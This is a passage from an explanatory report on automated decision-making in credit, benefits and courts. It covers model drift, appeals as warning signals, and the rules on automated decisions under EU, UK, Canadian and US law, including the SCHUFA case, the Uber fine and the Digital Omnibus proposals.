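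Fonseca and colleagues simulated this kind of competition, varying how many new people applied and how willing refused applicants were to change. They measured how often people who followed the advice got the result it led them to expect. The advice stayed reliable over time under only a small set of conditions. Because the applicants were simulated, the study can't show how often real lenders' advice goes out of date. The problem is smaller for a lender that can fund everyone above a fixed threshold.

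Developers can look for advice that would still work after moderate changes to the model. But Fonseca and colleagues cite research by Rawal and others that found more robust advice tends to require more of the applicant. A lender might have to ask for 80 points instead of 50, which would discourage some people who needed only 50.

A simpler solution is to put an expiry date on the advice and honour it until then. For example, the lender could promise to approve the applicant if her score reaches 650 within nine months and nothing else in her file gets worse. The lender would then bear the risk that its own model changes, and would make some bad loans after a shock. If it isn't willing to make that promise, it should tell her that the requirements may change.

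Model updates can complicate ordinary appeals too. Suppose a lender refuses someone in March because of a false record, retrains its model in April and hears her appeal in May. If it scores the corrected file with the new model, it may refuse her for a different reason. She should at least get the result that the March model would have given with the correct record, unless the lender can show that the old model was unsafe to use.

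### Appeals as an early warning

Appeals can give a lender evidence about its refusals within weeks, long before it learns which of its borrowers will default.

Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applicants a week. Normally 100 appeal and 20 win, though by chance alone the number of wins will usually vary between about 12 and 29. If a credit bureau changes how it records payment holidays and the lender's model starts treating them as missed payments, wins might rise to 40 a week. The lender could then stop automatically refusing people with payment holidays before any loan from that month had time to default.

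A problem that affects only one group can be hard to see in the total. About 3.5% of the child benefit cases were in Northern Ireland, too few to change the national figures much, but nine in ten of those claimants turned out to be eligible. An institution should therefore break down successful appeals by place, data source and reason for refusal.

An agency also has to choose the right signal for detecting wrong decisions. In the week of 15 September 2025, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open child benefit cases. Two weeks later the figure was 13%. After that jump, HMRC opened about 14,000 more cases with immediate suspensions. It noticed a problem around the middle of October. The calls weren't conclusive, since the ratio had briefly reached 10% in August, when there were few cases. Formal complaints would have been even less useful, because HMRC counted them across all its child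 benefit checks and saw no increase.

HMRC might have learned more from the outcomes of early replies if it had compared them with those in its pilot. Eligible people tend to settle their cases first, so a high share of early clearances is normal, but a much higher share than at the same stage of the pilot would have been a warning.

Government Technology reported that Michigan judges who heard appeals mentioned a problem with the data in many of their decisions. Judges can explain in a written ruling what is wrong, which a count of calls doesn't show, and even one ruling may justify suspending a rule. An agency could require someone to read every appeal it loses and check how many other decisions used the same data or reasoning.

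Publicity can also make appeals rise when the model hasn't changed. After a television report, more people may realise that they can appeal, and some may have weak cases. To tell whether publicity or a rise in errors is the cause, the institution can check a random sample of refusals that nobody has challenged. If the error rate among those refusals is steady, publicity is the more likely cause.

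Appeals will not increase if drift makes a model too lenient. When thieves learn to imitate grocery shoppers, the bank approves more fraudulent payments but does not wrongly block more customers, so nobody has a new reason to appeal. The first complaints will come from victims who have already lost money.

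## What the law lets a system decide alone

A bank could use the same model to refuse borrowers in Amsterdam, London and Chicago, but the borrowers would have different rights. In the European Union, the bank needs a specific legal ground to let its system refuse anyone without a person deciding. In the United Kingdom, the bank can usually let the system decide, as long as a refused borrower can then have a person review her case. In the United States, federal credit law lets the bank automate the whole refusal but requires it to give its main reasons.

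In all three legal systems, the factors that matter most are how far a person took part in the decision, how serious its effect is and what the borrower can do afterwards. None of the systems gives the final say to the model or the loan officer based on which makes fewer mistakes.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have a legal effect on someone or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if

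- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

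AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this EU rule as a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions. But a lender that qualifies for the contract exception can refuse applicants automatically and have a person review a refusal only if the applicant objects.

A lot depends on the word "necessary." Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it narrowly in guidelines they adopted in 2018, so automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accept that the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. On this reading, a lender with 40 applications a day would struggle to justify automatic refusals. One with 40,000 would have a much better argument, although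 the number of applications has no bearing on how good its model is.

The guidelines also explain that a person's involvement takes a decision outside the ban only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Token involvement doesn't count, so an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having a manager reject every low-scoring candidate without reading the applications.

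Automatic fraud checks can be lawful in several ways. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. A blocked €12 lunch payment may also be too minor for Article 22 to apply, though a week's freeze on an account that holds someone's wages is probably serious enough.

### When a score counts as the decision

In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply to a company that only produces scores, even if somebody else decides what to do with them.

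SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how its scoring worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

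The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without this rule, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, the agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the applicant would have no one to ask. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

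Under the ruling, a score's actual influence on the decision matters, rather than its official role. The law can therefore treat a system as having the final say even if it is officially only advisory, much as a system can have the final say in practice when the analyst using it is overworked.

The Court didn't say how strongly the third party must rely on the score. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, because in the Wisconsin bail trial the judge's decisions matched about 70% of the tool's recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them. A better test would be how often officials reach a different result after seeing the score, and whether they ever approve someone with a low score.

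### A right to an explanation

The Court addressed explanations of automated decisions in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested she might not pay.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how it had used them to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

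The company couldn't refuse to explain its method simply by calling it a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if her credit file had shown no missed payments in the past year. She can check whether she really missed a payment, but the explanation doesn't show whether missed payments still predict default as well as they did when the lender trained its model.

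### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined two Uber companies a total of €824,990,000 for automatically cutting drivers off from the platform. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

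According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If a system flagged possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ones to permanent removal.

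The Dutch authority found that no person took part in these decisions and that they were serious enough for Article 22 to apply, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* adds that Uber had failed to tell drivers properly that the decisions were automated. PPC Land dates the practice to 2018–2022, while other reports give 2020–2022.

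Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that Uber strongly disagreed with the decision, called the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it. The company said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer removes anyone permanently by automated means alone. These changes suggest that Uber could run its platform without the earlier practice, but they don't show that the practice was lawful.

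Uber also said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. That is a small number for such a large fine, but it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one year. The regulator hasn't published a total. We also don't know how many of the suspended drivers had done nothing wrong, but Uber could have broken the rule even if every suspected driver had cheated.

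The fine is a warning to firms that want to block at once and review afterwards. Uber's fraud suspensions were temporary, but the regulator still treated each one as a significant decision. This suggests that making a suspension temporary won't protect a company if the suspension stops someone from earning a living. The case doesn't make every automatic hold unlawful, since a bank's one-hour hold on a payment does far less harm.

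Token human review didn't help Uber either. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the deactivations, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the Article 22 right not to face automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it just as well.

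The second change matters more. The lender with 40 applications a day has enough staff to read them all easily, which is a strong argument against automatic refusal under the 2018 guidelines. Under the Commission's wording, this would no longer count against the lender. The lender would still have to show that it needed the automatic decision for the contract, and a refused applicant could still ask for a person.

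EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. The Commission's defenders can answer that the existing exceptions already allow many automatic decisions, and that the present test depends on the awkward question of whether staff could have done the work instead. That criticism of the test is fair, but the change would remove one of the few limits on automation that apply before a person is refused.

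The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, resisted at first. In February, it discussed its first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

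The Commission's looser reading of "necessary" survived, however. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, restates the right in its preamble, but the same paragraph appears to keep the point that a company may automate a decision even if a person could also make it. The draft adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A preamble can't override the articles of a law, but courts use it to interpret them, so the point about automating decisions could still help a lender.

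The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The technology-law society SCL's summary and the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) list changes on scientific research, data breaches, cookies and AI, but neither mentions any to Article 22. This is consistent with the governments having kept the ban, but a summary could easily leave out a sentence in the preamble.

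The European Parliament still had no position of its own on 24 November, and negotiations can't start until it adopts one. Its members have tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, citing noyb, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser rules, the centre-left has tried to keep the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. National leaders wanted agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

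Another part of the Commission's package would let organisations refuse more requests from people who want to see their own data, which could affect automated decisions even if Article 22 stays the same. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute apply the proposals to four past cases of workplace data abuse. In one, six Uber drivers used the existing right of access to learn how the company's systems affected their work. Under the proposals, Uber might have objected that the drivers were really gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A driver who can't obtain the data will find it hard to show that no person took part in the decision.

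### Judges and the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person made the decision, but the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include deciding who gets public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and helping judges interpret facts and law. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, so a bank could face the duties for high-risk systems for the model that refuses loans but not for the one that blocks payments.

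Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, and the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These duties don't require a person to decide every case. A lender could comply by having trained staff supervise thousands of automatic decisions, although it would still need a ground under Article 22 for automating them.

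The Act's preamble goes further for courts. AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity." This is the clearest statement in EU law that a machine shouldn't decide a court case, but it is in a recital, which is not binding.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Officials may still use AI to support their own assessment if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

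The duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Until the duties start, a refused borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

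France has a stricter rule for its courts. When a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, French data protection law bars the court from basing it on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule applies even when a human makes the final decision. A French judge therefore probably couldn't base a sentence on COMPAS, whose questionnaire includes questions about defendants' attitudes, even if she also considered everything else in the file. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a points table built from age, charges and past convictions.

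### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. For most automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of three special grounds. It can usually rely on the same legal bases as for any other use of personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards.

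Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps something like the old ban for decisions that use sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decisions it has made about them, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government change some of the details by regulation.

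In practice, the rules differ most for a lender before it starts refusing loans automatically. In the EU, it must first show that these refusals fit an exception, while in the UK it can start as soon as its safeguards are ready. Borrowers who complain about a refusal have similar rights in both places, but UK borrowers who never complain have lost the protection of a ban. This matters because so few people challenge decisions.

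Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. These cover only decisions with an adverse effect, while the general rules also cover favourable ones. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. An officer who simply approves a profile's result may therefore not count as meaningfully involved.

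The police can also skip the usual safeguards when this is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting an investigation or national security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the decision, so the review has to happen without a complaint.

Ministers can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A future government could use this power to close loopholes or to treat a very brief check as enough.

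On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office issued draft guidance on the new rules. Some employers in its recruitment report wrongly thought that their staff made the decisions. These employers may owe candidates safeguards that they have never set up.

### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, according to how much it could affect people and how hard the effects would be to reverse.

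The directive lets a system decide alone at the first two levels, where effects are usually brief or easy to reverse, but requires a person to make the final decision at the third and fourth, where effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. Who decides depends on the amount of harm, not on the model's confidence in a particular case, so a system at level three can't decide even its most obvious cases alone.

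The directive doesn't cover banks, private employers or courts, though its approach would make good sense for a bank choosing between a one-hour hold and a week-long freeze. It also relies on departments to rate their own systems, and a department that wants to automate has a reason to rate the effects as mild.

### American rules for courts, credit and health insurance

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend on the type of decision and often on the state.

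In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known case on sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a secret method. The court answered that he could at least check the questionnaire answers and public records behind his score. It ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in a sentence. Reports containing scores must also warn judges about the tool's limits. A Wisconsin judge can therefore consider a kind of score that a French judge probably couldn't rely on at all.

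Lenders have much more freedom under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a model refused her, so adding a token reviewer doesn't reduce it. But these rules give her no right to make a person reconsider, even if the reasons show that the lender used a false record.

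Some states require a person to make or review certain kinds of refusal. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional can do that, though software can approve treatment. Arizona passed a law in 2025 requiring a doctor to review certain claims before an insurer denies them.

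California has also adopted broader rules under its consumer privacy law. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The rules count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the system's output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Much of this will not apply to many lenders, because the privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

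### What triggers protection

| Rule | When it applies | May the system decide first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | No real human involvement, and a legal or similarly serious effect | Only under an exception |
| UK, general rules | No meaningful human involvement, and a legal or similarly serious effect | Usually, with safeguards |
| UK, law enforcement | As above, but only for adverse effects | Usually, with safeguards or a prompt review |
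| Canada, federal departments | The system makes or helps to make an administrative decision | At the two lower levels of impact |
| California, privacy rules from 2027 | Technology replaces a human in an important decision | Yes, with notice and an opt-out or appeal |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit by any method | Yes, with reasons |

A rule that applies only when no person is involved in a decision gives institutions a reason to involve one. Suppose a lender has an employee spend 20 seconds on each of the system's refusals and confirm them all. If a regulator accepts this as human involvement, the borrower could lose her right under the GDPR to contest the decision, even though the review did not improve it. Regulators have added conditions, such as that the involvement be "meaningful," but to apply them they have to find out what the employee did in those 20 seconds.

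American credit law avoids this problem because its duty to give reasons applies to every refusal. Canada mostly avoids it too, since its directive also covers systems that only assist officials. These triggers are easier to check, because a regulator can tell whether a lender refused someone much more easily than whether its employee was paying attention.

All these rules do more about wrongful refusals than about outdated approvals, which borrowers have little reason to contest.

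### Drift and minimum reliability

None of these rules sets a minimum precision or a maximum error rate, but several deal with the danger that a model will go out of date.

The most direct rule is an old American credit regulation. If a lender wants its scoring system to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, the system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound." The lender must build it from applicants within a "reasonable preceding period," validate it by accepted statistical methods, revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep it predictive. This is fairly close to Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but it applies only to systems that use age, and the regulation sets no interval for revalidation. A lender that revalidated its model at the end of 2019 could still have met the requirement in April 2020 even if the model no longer worked.

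*Loomis* also addresses drift by requiring that Wisconsin judges be warned, among other things, that risk tools need constant monitoring and adjustment because populations change. The advice is good, but a judge reading it has no way to tell whether anyone has done the monitoring. The court didn't forbid the use of a tool that nobody had updated.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that a public authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also understand the system and its later changes well enough to explain a decision in detail. The ruling does not address the more common cause of drift, which is that conditions change while the model stays fixed.

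Canada requires departments to check that a system's data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and to monitor its results. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should use appropriate statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors. Neither Canada's rules nor the preamble sets a maximum error rate.

The AI Act will have the most detailed duties once they apply. Providers must

- test a system against measures and thresholds that they set in advance
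- state its accuracy in the instructions
- keep it appropriately accurate throughout its life
- monitor how it performs after they sell it.

If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will distort what the system learns next. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so a lender could buy a system that meets all of them and is still too inaccurate for the lender's costs and customers.

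The Act's transitional rules also weaken these duties for older systems, where they may matter most. A private company's high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A lender therefore has a reason to keep an ageing model unchanged, because a thorough redesign could make the duties apply.
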